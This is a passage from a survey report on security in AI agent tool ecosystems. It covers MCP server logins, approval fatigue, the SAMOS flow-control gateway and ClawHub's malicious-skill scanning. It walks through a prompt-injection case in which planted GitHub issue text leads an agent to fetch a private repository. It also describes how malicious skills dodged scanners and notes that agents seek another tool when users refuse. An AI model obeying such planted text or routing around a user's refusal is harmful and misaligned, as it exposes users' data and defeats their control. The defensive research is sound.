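| MCP server with a login | Check every request, refuse tokens for other services, and never accept a handle as proof of identity | Tie handles to users and name the scopes a request needs |
| Authorization server | Follow the security rules of OAuth 2.1 | Include its name in its replies |

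These requirements take effect only in software whose developers implement them. MCP has required servers to refuse tokens issued for other services since June 2025, but in October 2026 servers built with the project's own TypeScript SDK could still accept them.

### How many servers have no login

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines logins on MCP servers across the internet. The team, mostly from Fudan University, found 28,715 candidates through two search engines that catalogue internet-connected machines. They sent each one an MCP handshake, and 7,973 responded as working servers.

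| Login | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A later census, in Pouryousef and colleagues' study of advertising, supports the first figure. About 39% of the endpoints that either listed their tools or required credentials were open.

A missing login isn't necessarily a fault. A weather server has no accounts to protect, and its operator learns less about people who don't log in. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations that didn't seem to contain sensitive data. But one server, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 customer records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

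*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth. This includes servers with fixed tokens or keys, so it isn't the share without a login. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%. Fixed tokens don't always offer much protection, though. In the cases *Exposed by Design* documents, they were often predictable or empty.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Many of the flaws could expose sensitive data or let an attacker take over an account. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The researchers tested only servers that offered this kind of registration, and they had to exclude many that didn't work or that only a company's staff could access. The 119 make up about 5% of the OAuth servers they found, so the results may not hold for the others.

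The new registration method may remove some of these flaws but not all. According to the project's guidance, a client's published description shows who controls a web domain, but not which program on the user's computer is waiting for the login code. A malicious program could still pose as a well-known client.

### Local servers and phone permissions

OAuth scopes don't limit what a server's code can do on the user's own computer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the code of 2,562 MCP applications from one marketplace for functions that use the computer's resources. They found network functions in 1,438 applications (56%), system functions, such as starting other programs, in 1,237 (48%), file functions in 613 (24%) and sensitive memory functions in 25 (1%). The paper calls these threats, although some tools need them to work, such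 as a weather tool that gets forecasts over the network. The figures show how many applications contained these functions, not how many misused them, and may be too low because the analysis skipped code from outside packages.

On a phone, app permissions would control many of these functions. A local MCP server often runs with all the rights of the program that started it, and the user has no comparable switch for its access to files or the network. MCP's guidance recommends, but doesn't require, that hosts run local servers in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access. A sandbox would share a weakness of phone permissions. As the research on SDKs showed, phone permissions control whether an app can read the location, but not which companies receive it afterwards.

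### What users must approve

The overview page of the Model Context Protocol specification states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" is in lower case, and under the specification's own convention the word is binding only in capital letters. The page also says that the protocol can't enforce consent.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that host applications ask for confirmation. It also recommends that hosts show the user the inputs before sending them, to prevent data from leaking. Because none of this is required, a host that runs every call without asking can still comply with the protocol.

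The guidance is stricter about installing local servers. A host that offers one-click setup must first show the complete command it will run and get the user's approval. This protects users from some malicious installers, but the command doesn't show what data the tool will later receive.

In the bank example, approval works only if the prompt shows what the agent is about to send. A user would probably notice the fertility clinic in a message to their landlord if the prompt showed the full email, but couldn't if it only asked whether to allow the mail tool. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) names ChatGPT Actions and the default settings of the agent Manus as examples of prompts with minimal information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the raw command by default, which technical users can judge but most other people can't.

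### Why a "read-only" label is not enough

A host could request user approval less often if it could identify harmless tools. MCP servers can annotate their tools for this purpose. One annotation marks a tool as read-only, meaning it changes nothing. Others indicate whether the tool's changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a server provides no annotations, the host should assume the riskiest value for each.

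The server's developer writes these labels, and a dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The MCP project's post on annotations describes an early disagreement in which Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

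In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. postmark-mcp would have passed that test.

Even an accurate label can mislead. The weather tool is read-only, because looking up a forecast changes nothing, but its operator receives the full query. If a host skips the approval prompt for read-only tools, nobody checks whether the model has added the user's new address to the query. The label for contact with the outside world is more relevant to leaks, but it doesn't show what data the tool receives or who runs it.

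Staff at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed annotations for trust and sensitivity, which would cover more of this. The proposal was still a draft in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol project's page on its annotations group.

### Approval fatigue

Each prompt takes attention, and an agent on a long task may produce hundreds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and the files they work on, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had automatic approval, in some cases because the user had turned on a "YOLO mode" that never asks. In 31, the prompt was too uninformative for a sound decision. (Some reports must belong to both groups.)

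The sample leaves out most of the cases where a prompt stopped a bad action, because those are unlikely to end up in a report. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often people approve prompts without reading them. It also concerns files rather than leaks to outside companies. Still, it suggests that many users turn approvals off, and that asking more often could lead more users to do so.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. This matters when a host offers to remember a choice, because a user who chooses "always allow" for the mail tool after ten harmless emails has also approved the eleventh, whatever it contains and whoever receives it. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user refuses a request. If the user refuses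 to let the agent email the payments, it might try to share them through a different tool.

Some products let software answer the prompts instead. Claude Code introduced its Auto Mode partly to reduce approval fatigue. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases where agents took more power than the user's ambiguous request justified. It also cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between constant prompts and automated decisions they can't inspect.

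Users can write rules in advance, such as "never email bank data to anyone but my accountant". This avoids most approval prompts, but a rule may not fit a later task. The rule in this example would block the agent from emailing bank data to the user's landlord, whom the user forgot to include.

### SAMOS: flow rules in a gateway

Instructing the model to follow a rule like the one about the accountant may not work, especially when planted text contradicts the instruction. Information-flow control enforces such rules in ordinary code outside the model. The code labels data by its origin or sensitivity and blocks any call that would send it somewhere the rules forbid, even if the model has been manipulated into making that call.

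*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, a system of this kind for MCP. SAMOS runs in a gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through. To install it, the user replaces the servers in the host's settings with the gateway's address.

SAMOS labels tools instead of individual pieces of data. Each tool has one label for how confidential the data it reads is and another for how confidential the place it writes to is, and each label is either high or low. For example, a tool that reads private repositories has a high reading label, and one that writes to a public repository has a low writing label. Developers or administrators can also list what a tool needs to work, such as particular web addresses, folders or programs. The gateway also labels the whole session and updates that label as the agent uses tools.

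Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs had demonstrated:

1. The user asks the agent to deal with the issues in a public repository.
2. The agent reads the issues, including the planted one. Since they are public, the gateway labels the session low.
3. The planted text makes the agent try to open a private repository, which has a high label.
4. The gateway blocks the call, because a session with public content may not read private data.

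The model still follows the planted text, but the agent can't publish the private data because it never receives it.

On GitHub's real server, the same tool can open both public and private repositories, so a fixed label on the tool can't be right for both. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report how confidential each repository is, or splitting it into two tools. Both require work from the server's developer, and the second also relies on the agent to choose the right tool.

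### What the flow rules cost

The bank example shows that such coarse rules can block useful work. If the agent checks the weather first, the session gets a low label, and the gateway refuses to open the bank account. If it starts with the bank, the session gets a high label, and the gateway should refuse to send anything to the landlord or the weather company, which both count as low destinations. The agent can't complete the user's request in either order, even if it would send the weather company only "Leeds, Saturday".

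An administrator could write more permissive rules, and Ntousakis suggests that a separate agent with its own session could handle the public part of a task. A separate agent would work for the weather query but not for the email, because the landlord needs an amount that comes from the bank.

Asking the user about that one flow would help, because they would see one prompt about bank data going to the landlord instead of a prompt for every call, and might actually read it. The Model Context Protocol project's post on annotations describes a similar idea, in which the host becomes stricter about approvals after the agent has read outside text.

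Ntousakis tests SAMOS only on the GitHub case, and reports no figures for how many attacks the system stops, how many legitimate tasks it blocks or how much delay the gateway adds. He concludes that SAMOS can stop the attack while preserving the original functionality, but one example can't establish that for other tasks. People also have to label every tool by hand, and one wrong label could let data leak or block a legitimate transfer.

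Another difficulty is that SAMOS starts a new session when a client connects to a server, but the July revision removed sessions from the protocol. A gateway for the new version would need its own way of recognising which calls belong to the same conversation. However, each request to a remote server now carries the tool's name in a header, which the Model Context Protocol project intended partly to let gateways allow or refuse requests without reading the rest of the request.

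### Labelling data instead of tools

Two other systems, CaMeL and FIDES, attach labels to the data itself. According to Ntousakis, CaMeL applies its security rules through a custom Python interpreter. FIDES works in the part of the agent that plans tool calls, and can keep selected tool results out of the model's memory.

Labels on data would suit the bank example better. The agent could send "Leeds" to the weather company even after reading the bank account, because the word came from the user, but it could not include the payments, which came from the bank. A rule could also let the agent send the deposit's amount to the landlord while blocking the rest of the month's payments. But somebody has to write that exception, and Ntousakis argues that labelling data in such detail is hard in practice.

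Tracking data is also difficult to do completely. Even with MCPHunt's guard in place, about half of the web-page runs still leaked.

SAMOS has no defence against a dishonest tool, because it assumes that tools behave as their labels describe. The gateway can check the email that the agent passes to the mail server, but it can't check a blind copy that the server's code adds afterwards, as postmark-mcp's did. A flow rule could keep the fertility clinic out of the email, but the operator would still learn how much deposit the user paid and to whom.

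## ClawHub: automatic scanning of an open marketplace

Logins, approvals and flow rules apply to tools that a user has already chosen. A marketplace can act earlier by refusing to distribute harmful tools. ClawHub, the public marketplace for skills for the OpenClaw agent, has tried to do this mainly through automatic scanning. Researchers have repeatedly downloaded most of its catalogue, so outsiders can check much of what the scanning achieved.

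OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. It runs on the user's computer, where it can execute commands, open files and contact websites, and many people connect it to their email, calendar and messages. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a harmful skill can reach almost the whole computer unless the user restricts the agent.

Publishers needed little more than a GitHub account to post a skill on ClawHub. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's API leaked the email address behind each publisher's GitHub account. The ClawHub website did not display these addresses, and GitHub hides them by default.

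### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi, the company that had discovered the theft by postmark-mcp, checked every skill on ClawHub in early February 2026. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills (12%) were malicious. An OpenClaw agent did part of the analysis, and the researcher Oren Yomtov confirmed each finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

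The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools, finance assistants and connectors for Gmail and Google Drive. Their instructions told the user to install another program before the skill would work. On a Mac, that program collected passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, chat logs and documents. None of this data went through a tool call, so a record of the agent's calls would not have shown the theft. Another skill, outside the campaign, claimed to report the weather but sent the agent's file of keys to an outside address.

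VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware, found the same pattern. By February 2 it had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills, and a single ClawHub account had published 314 malicious ones. No antivirus engine flagged the finance skill that VirusTotal used as an example, because it contained almost no code. Instead, its written instructions sent the user elsewhere to get the malware. VirusTotal detected it with Code Insight, which uses a language model to read the whole skill and summarise what it would do.

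Other counts from ClawHub's early months vary widely. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand in an older copy of ClawHub, but its reviewers did not have time to check everything their software had flagged. The security company Bitdefender judged about 17% of the skills it analysed to be malicious. Koi's 12% depends almost entirely on ClawHavoc. Excluding that campaign's skills, Koi found six malicious skills among the remaining 2,522, or 0.24%. Its high figure therefore reflects how much one group could publish before anyone stopped it.

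### VirusTotal scanning and its first gap

Within days, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. OpenClaw describes the process as follows:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a bundle and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the files change.
2. It looks up the fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has not analysed that bundle before, ClawHub uploads it.
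3. VirusTotal checks the files for known malware, and Code Insight gives a verdict on the skill as a whole.
4. ClawHub approves benign skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of malicious ones.
5. It scans all active skills again every day.

The daily rescans are meant to catch skills that become harmful after approval. They should help when VirusTotal has new information about files it previously rated clean. They are less useful if the harmful part is on another website, because the site's owner can change that part without changing the skill.

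Attackers took advantage of this almost at once. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills from two accounts that sent users to a convincing imitation of an official OpenClaw site. The skills themselves contained no harmful code, and the scan did not stop them. The imitation site's host had taken it offline by February 9.

OpenClaw had warned that the scanning was "not a silver bullet" and that a clean result did not mean a skill was safe. It also let signed-in users report suspicious skills, according to The Hacker News. But OpenSourceMalware found that malicious skills taken down from ClawHub remained in OpenClaw's public GitHub archive of the marketplace's skills, so anyone who copied the archive also got them.

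### Growth and the lack of human review

ClawHub soon had far too many listings for a few people to read. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the number of listings rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in the 91 days to June 22. Of the listings visible in June, 63% dated from March and April.

Users did little to help check the listings. Only 1.72% of the listings had a comment, and 77.86% had neither a comment nor a star. Yet 85% of the skills whose text the researchers' software could read mentioned at least one powerful ability, most often running commands or using the network. The software only matched words and settings, so a match does not mean that a skill used the ability, let alone misused it.

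A cautious user might look for skills that many others have downloaded, but popularity turned out to be an unreliable guide to whether a skill would last. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple features, including downloads, stars and number of versions, were linked to a skill still being on ClawHub later. None gave a stable answer. Among all the June listings, skills with more downloads were likelier to remain in July, but among those created by March 20 they were less likely to. (A skill can also disappear for harmless reasons, so this is not a test of safety.)

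Software therefore had to do most of the checking, and ClawHub added more scanning tools. A rule-based scanner looks for dangerous patterns in a skill's text and code. SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA, examines what the instructions would let an agent do. ClawScan, ClawHub's own review, uses a language model to assess the scanners' results along with information about the skill's origin, and gives the final verdict. ClawHub later added AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese company Tencent.

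### Five skills that stayed available

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main defences. The team found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

Two skills posed as assistants for a stock-charting service and installed programs that steal data from Macs. They used nearly the same method as ClawHavoc, three months after Koi had described it. As of mid-May, ClawHub's automatic audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill delivered the same malware as the original campaign but contained a file too large for many scanners to process. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly reported this skill in March, but people could still download it in May.

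The other two skills were designed to make money. One gave financial advice and made every recommendation through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time by editing a list on an outside server. This is more aggressive than the affiliate links that Pouryousef and colleagues found in MCP results, because the skill told the agent what to recommend. The last skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before anyone else. Unit 42 does not report that either skill took personal data, so only three of the five are cases of data theft.

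ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42's finding proves that harmful skills got through, but the rate can't be calculated because Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such skills, and the report lists Koi's software among the company's products, so Koi and Unit 42 share a commercial interest in the subject.

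### How often the scanners agree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares the findings of three scanners on 67,453 skills from a May 31 copy of ClawHub.

| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared abilities | 32,856 (48.71%) |
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, checked against known threats | 5,225 (7.75%) |
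| Rule-based scanner | Patterns in text and code | 4,434 (6.57%) |

More than half of the skills (35,600) were flagged by at least one of the three scanners. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

These figures make the scanners appear to disagree more than they do. SkillSpector flagged so many skills that the other two scanners could not have matched most of its flags. It accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged. The rule-based scanner flagged only 6.57% of skills, so all three scanners could have flagged at most that share. The overlap is also somewhat larger than chance predicts. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the rule-based scanner flagged, compared with 49% of all skills. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when two scanners agree only as often as chance predicts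 and 1 when they always agree. It was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners.

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different dangers. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. This fits the argument, since antivirus engines recognise known malware and SkillSpector does not look for it. However, ClawScan already had the scanners' results, so its verdicts are not an independent check. Ordinary mistakes would also produce low agreement, and the study has no human judgments to separate the two explanations. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA and were assessing their own organisations' tools, though they state plainly that their labels are automatic.

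Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with the judgment of two people, who read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which raised a definite concern that someone should review. By this standard, a scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills that deserved a flag, VirusTotal caught 25% and the rule-based scanner caught 22%. About 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also deserved a flag. But deserving review is a much broader category than being malicious. The sample also came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files still matched an archived copy from March, so the rates may not hold for ClawHub as a whole.

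Scanners on other marketplaces also disagree. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from a directory called Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

Scan results are difficult to compare over time. In the same study's March data, VirusTotal had flagged 36.20% of the ClawHub skills that had a result, and OpenClaw's own scanner had flagged 41.93%. By the end of May, VirusTotal's share had fallen to 7.75%. Neither study explains the drop. ClawHub may have removed many flagged skills, or the thousands of new ones may have been less harmful. The two teams may also have counted different parts of VirusTotal's report.

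### A flag is not proof of theft

Many flagged skills do something risky for a good reason. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 cases, none from ClawHub, in which two tools had flagged a skill. For each case, a language model read part of the software project that the skill belonged to. If a backup skill copies files to a server, for example, and the project is a backup service, the user probably wants the copying. Only 15 cases (0.52%) involved a project that still looked suspicious.

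That figure may be too reassuring, because an attacker can write a project that matches the skill. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and considered them all benign, but a sample of 18 would probably contain no malicious project even if 2% of all the projects were malicious. The researchers left out ClawHub's skills because ClawHub hosts the files itself, without a surrounding project to read.

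Sending data to an outside company is a particularly poor sign of malice. SkillSpector warned of data leaving the computer in 2.9% of the skills that ClawScan judged clean and 3.9% of those it judged suspicious. A legitimate skill may need to send data out, as an email summariser does when it delivers its summary. One skill that handles health data and login tokens got SkillSpector's highest risk score, 100, but a clean verdict from ClawScan. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, since the score describes the risk the user is accepting and the verdict reflects the skill's openness about it.

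A clean verdict does not rule out a leak, because a skill could openly send its operator far more data than a task needs without any of these scanners flagging it as malicious.

### Testing detectors on known skills

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of six detectors by testing them on seven collections of skills already known to be malicious or harmless. The paper's summary gives the total as 1,147 skills, but its table lists 886 malicious and 591 harmless ones, or 1,477 in all. The detectors' results also add up to 1,477, so the number in the summary is probably a mistake.

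The table shows five of the detectors. Four use a language model, and their rows give the results with whichever of three models scored best overall.

| Detector | Marketplaces that use it | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | None | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | SkillMD | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8% | 22.2% |
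| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| ClawHub's rule engine | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |

The best detector overall, skill-vetter, is a skill that anyone can install from ClawHub, but no marketplace uses it for its own checks. Users have to be careful when installing scanners, because Koi found malicious skills that posed as them. Cisco's skill-scanner did best among the detectors that marketplaces use. It missed fewer malicious skills than skill-vetter but flagged nearly three times as many benign ones. ClawHub's rule engine almost never flagged a skill, but every skill it flagged was malicious.

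A more expensive model did not guarantee better results. Skill-vetter cost about a tenth of a cent per skill with Qwen3.6, a small open-weight model, and about 51 cents with GPT-5.4. It flagged 30.8% of benign skills when run with GPT-5.4. Checking the 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues collected for another part of their study would cost roughly $100 with Qwen3.6 and $43,000 with GPT-5.4.

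Some detectors also gave different verdicts on the same skill when run again. The researchers ran SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard three times on one collection of real skills, using Qwen3.6. SkillSpector's verdict changed for 57.4% of the skills, and AI-Infra-Guard's changed for 64.3%. A daily rescan with such a detector could therefore reverse the verdict on an unchanged skill.

Many false alarms occurred because detectors treated a sensitive action as malicious without checking its purpose. One detector blocked a phone-call skill for sending a key to an outside company, but that company had issued the key and needed it for the login.

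Rule-based detectors missed harmful behaviour mostly because they failed to recognise it. Detectors that used a language model often recognised it but rated it as too minor or dismissed it as outside their task. These errors account for 64.3% to 90.4% of their misses, depending on the detector, and may be easier to fix. When the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address them, its overall score improved in eight of nine tests.

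The error rates are less certain than they appear. Researchers wrote 643 of the 886 malicious skills for benchmarks. On the two collections of real malicious skills, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed 12.6% of the skills in one and 5.4% in the other. Experts also disagree about what counts as malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed 157 skills as malicious in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, the source of one of these collections. Yang and colleagues reviewed those skills and agreed about only 95.

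### Why most flags can be wrong

When a detector flags 6.3% of benign skills, the reliability of its flags depends on the base rate, the share of all skills that are malicious.

Liu and colleagues provide a low estimate of the share of skills that are malicious. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two directories other than ClawHub, neither of which vetted its listings. Software flagged 4,287 of them, which the researchers ran in isolated environments containing fake keys. They reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the total. The true share could be higher, because they never ran the skills that the software didn't flag. Koi's February count from ClawHub gives a high estimate of 12%.

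Suppose skill-vetter checks 10,000 skills, of which 16 (0.16%) are malicious. It misses 7.0% of the malicious skills, so it catches about 15. It also flags 6.3% of the 9,984 benign skills, or about 629. Only about 2% of the 644 flagged skills are therefore malicious.

If 12% of the skills are malicious, the detector catches 1,116 of the 1,200 malicious skills and wrongly flags 554 of the 8,800 benign ones. About two thirds of its flags are now correct, although its error rates are the same as before.

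A count from ClawHub in April falls between these two. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used its own scanner, test runs and manual checks to confirm 627 malicious skills among 66,157, or 0.95%.

| Share malicious | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 15 | 1 | 629 | 2% |
| 0.95% | 88 | 7 | 624 | 12% |
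| 12% | 1,116 | 84 | 554 | 67% |

With Cisco's skill-scanner, the share of correct flags would be under 1% in the first case and about 42% in the last.

As a marketplace gets cleaner, its warnings become less reliable, even if its scanner stays the same. This makes automatic blocking more harmful to honest authors and helps explain why ClawHub leaves suspicious skills available. But users learn to ignore warnings that are mostly wrong, much as they learn to ignore constant approval prompts. At the end of May, ClawScan rated 37.8% of ClawHub's skills as suspicious. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills that Yang and colleagues later collected.

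Flags are more useful to a marketplace that uses them to decide which skills people should read. At the April rate, skill-vetter would flag about 4,900 of the 68,096 skills that ClawHub listed in mid-July, and about 600 of those would be malicious. Reading 4,900 skills is a lot of work, but much less than reading every skill before listing it.

### Did scanning help?

The share of malicious skills on ClawHub almost certainly fell, from 12% in early February to roughly 1% in April. The two counts used different methods, but even if the April count missed half of the malicious skills, the share would have been under 2%.

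Scanning doesn't fully explain the drop in the share of malicious skills, because ClawHub grew more than twentyfold between February and April. If the number of malicious skills had stayed at 341, growth alone would have reduced their share to about 0.5%. The number actually rose to 627. Koi had also given ClawHub a complete list of the malicious skills it had found, so many of the early removals may have had nothing to do with VirusTotal.

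There is better evidence that malicious skills did not stay up for long. By July 15, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable on ClawHub, according to *From Instructions to Exploits*. ClawHub had labelled 19 of these as malicious and four as suspicious. Ordinary skills disappeared much more slowly. Of all the skills listed on June 22, 97.5% were still there on July 14, though that is a shorter period. The July count doesn't show why the malicious skills were removed. The scanners may have caught them, outside researchers may have reported them, or the publishers may have taken them down.

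Scanning probably works best against malware that antivirus companies already know, since VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict. It was less effective when attackers moved the harmful part to another website, which they did within days. The Mac malware that Unit 42 found in May shows that a well-known trick could still work.

Nobody can make a proper before-and-after comparison from the published data. ClawHub began scanning all skills at about the same time, which left no unscanned group for comparison. Publishers who gave up because of the scanning left no trace, and those who stayed changed their methods. Some of the evidence has also disappeared. Xiong and Zhang found that the public GitHub archive became inaccessible after March and that ClawHub stopped providing the text of users' comments. Closing the archive at least ended the distribution of removed malware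 that OpenSourceMalware had complained about, but it also took away the best record of what ClawHub had offered.

Counting malicious skills is also a crude way to measure harm. The most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47% of all downloads, so one malicious skill in that group could expose more people than dozens that few people install. The number of downloads each malicious skill received before ClawHub blocked it would be a more useful measure. ClawHub could calculate this from its own records if it has kept the dates of downloads and blocks.

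## Stores that review tools before listing them

ClawHub lets almost anyone publish skills and checks most of them only with software. Other stores list a tool only after it passes a review. OpenAI and Anthropic do this for tools that connect to their assistants, though OpenAI did not promise to review the GPTs that Wu and colleagues audited in 2024. Such reviews predate AI agents, and researchers have studied how well they worked for voice apps and browser extensions.

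### Alexa certification

Outside developers can write voice apps, called skills, for Amazon's assistant, Alexa. These are unrelated to the folders of instructions, also called skills, that agents load. The developer registers the phrases users can say and the kinds of answers the app accepts. The code that decides what the app replies usually runs on a server the developer controls, where Amazon's reviewers can't read it. Remote MCP servers are similar in that the host can read their schema but not their code.

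Amazon certifies each app before listing it, and Google had a similar process for its assistant. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) tested both by submitting 615 apps, each designed to break one of 55 rules. Some apps contained advertising or hate speech. Others collected data they shouldn't have, such as passport numbers in a travel app and children's names in a story app.

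| Apps submitted | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 Alexa apps on the first submission and rejected the other 41, mostly for privacy violations. The researchers changed those apps so the violation didn't appear in the first few sessions, and Amazon approved all of them, 38 on the second submission. Even with the same change, 233 of the Google apps never passed.

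Amazon's testers normally listened to fewer than three of an app's replies, so a violation that came later was easy to miss. Amazon also relied heavily on a form in which developers described their own data collection. For one children's app, the researchers stated on the form that it did not collect personal information. Their database showed that Amazon's tester had given the app a full name, but Amazon still approved it.

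The 100% figure shows that a determined developer could get any of these violations through, given enough attempts. Certification still had some effect, since Amazon rejected about one app in six on the first attempt. *SkillScanner* (2023) found some evidence that certification also corrects honest mistakes. Researchers compared the code of 93 Alexa apps with the published versions. In the code, 14 had a missing privacy policy or an invalid name, and all 14 appeared in the store with the problem fixed. Amazon's reviewers may have insisted on the changes. A reviewer can find these faults without using the app for long.

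Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added further checks, so the pass rates describe the process as it was in 2019 and 2020. But more checks before listing wouldn't have prevented the change described in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021). The researchers published a trip planner that asked for nothing sensitive. After Amazon approved it, they changed the code on their server so that the app asked for the user's phone number, supposedly to text them the itinerary. Amazon required recertification if a developer changed the registered phrases, but not if they changed the server's replies.

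Lentzsch and colleagues also published apps under the names of Microsoft, Samsung and Ring without those companies' involvement. Amazon objected when they tried to use Philips's name. The researchers took this inconsistency as a sign that individual employees were checking names by hand.

*When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that the design of these platforms makes certification intractable, and that stores that resemble phone app stores give users misplaced confidence. This may be too pessimistic about simple faults, given the corrections that *SkillScanner* found and Google's much higher rejection rate. The argument is more convincing about what happens on a developer's server, which testing before publication cannot determine.

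### Urban VPN

Browser extensions are easier to inspect than voice apps because their code runs on the user's computer. In December 2025, Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension for private browsing, was sending its users' conversations with ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to its publisher's servers, even when the VPN was off. Users could stop this only by uninstalling the extension.

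The extension's publisher added the code in version 5.5.0, released on July 9, 2025. Browsers install such updates automatically, so someone who had installed the extension a year earlier for its VPN got the new function without choosing it.

Koi found the same code in three other products from the publisher, including an ad blocker. The extensions had more than 8 million users across the Chrome and Edge stores. Not all of them will have used an AI service, so the publisher must have collected conversations from fewer people than that. Seven of the eight listings had a "Featured" badge from Google or Microsoft. Google awards its badge only after its staff review an extension.

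Koi concluded that Google's reviewer had either missed the code or accepted it. But Koi doesn't give the date of the review. If Google awarded the badge before July 2025, the reviewer may have checked a version that collected no conversations, and the badge would have become misleading only afterwards.

A reviewer could have found one warning sign without reading any code. The publisher declared in the Chrome store that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses, but stated in its privacy policy that it disclosed AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes" and shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker. Google prohibits extensions from passing user data to data brokers.

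Collecting the conversations was a leak even for users who clicked to accept it, because a VPN doesn't need the text of a conversation with a chatbot. New users saw a consent screen that mentioned "ChatAI communication" but presented the collection as a way to protect them, and people who had installed the extension before July never saw that screen. Koi sells software for detecting such extensions and has an interest in showing that store reviews fail, but the publisher's own policy confirms the collection.

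### What OpenAI, Anthropic and the MCP registry check

OpenAI's directory lists plugins for ChatGPT and Codex, and Anthropic's lists connectors, which is Anthropic's name for MCP servers that work with Claude. The Model Context Protocol project launched the official MCP registry as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The registry is a public catalogue that other marketplaces copy from. The table shows the two directories' rules as of late 2026 and the registry's as of mid-2026.

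| Check | OpenAI's plugin directory | Anthropic's connector directory | Official MCP registry |
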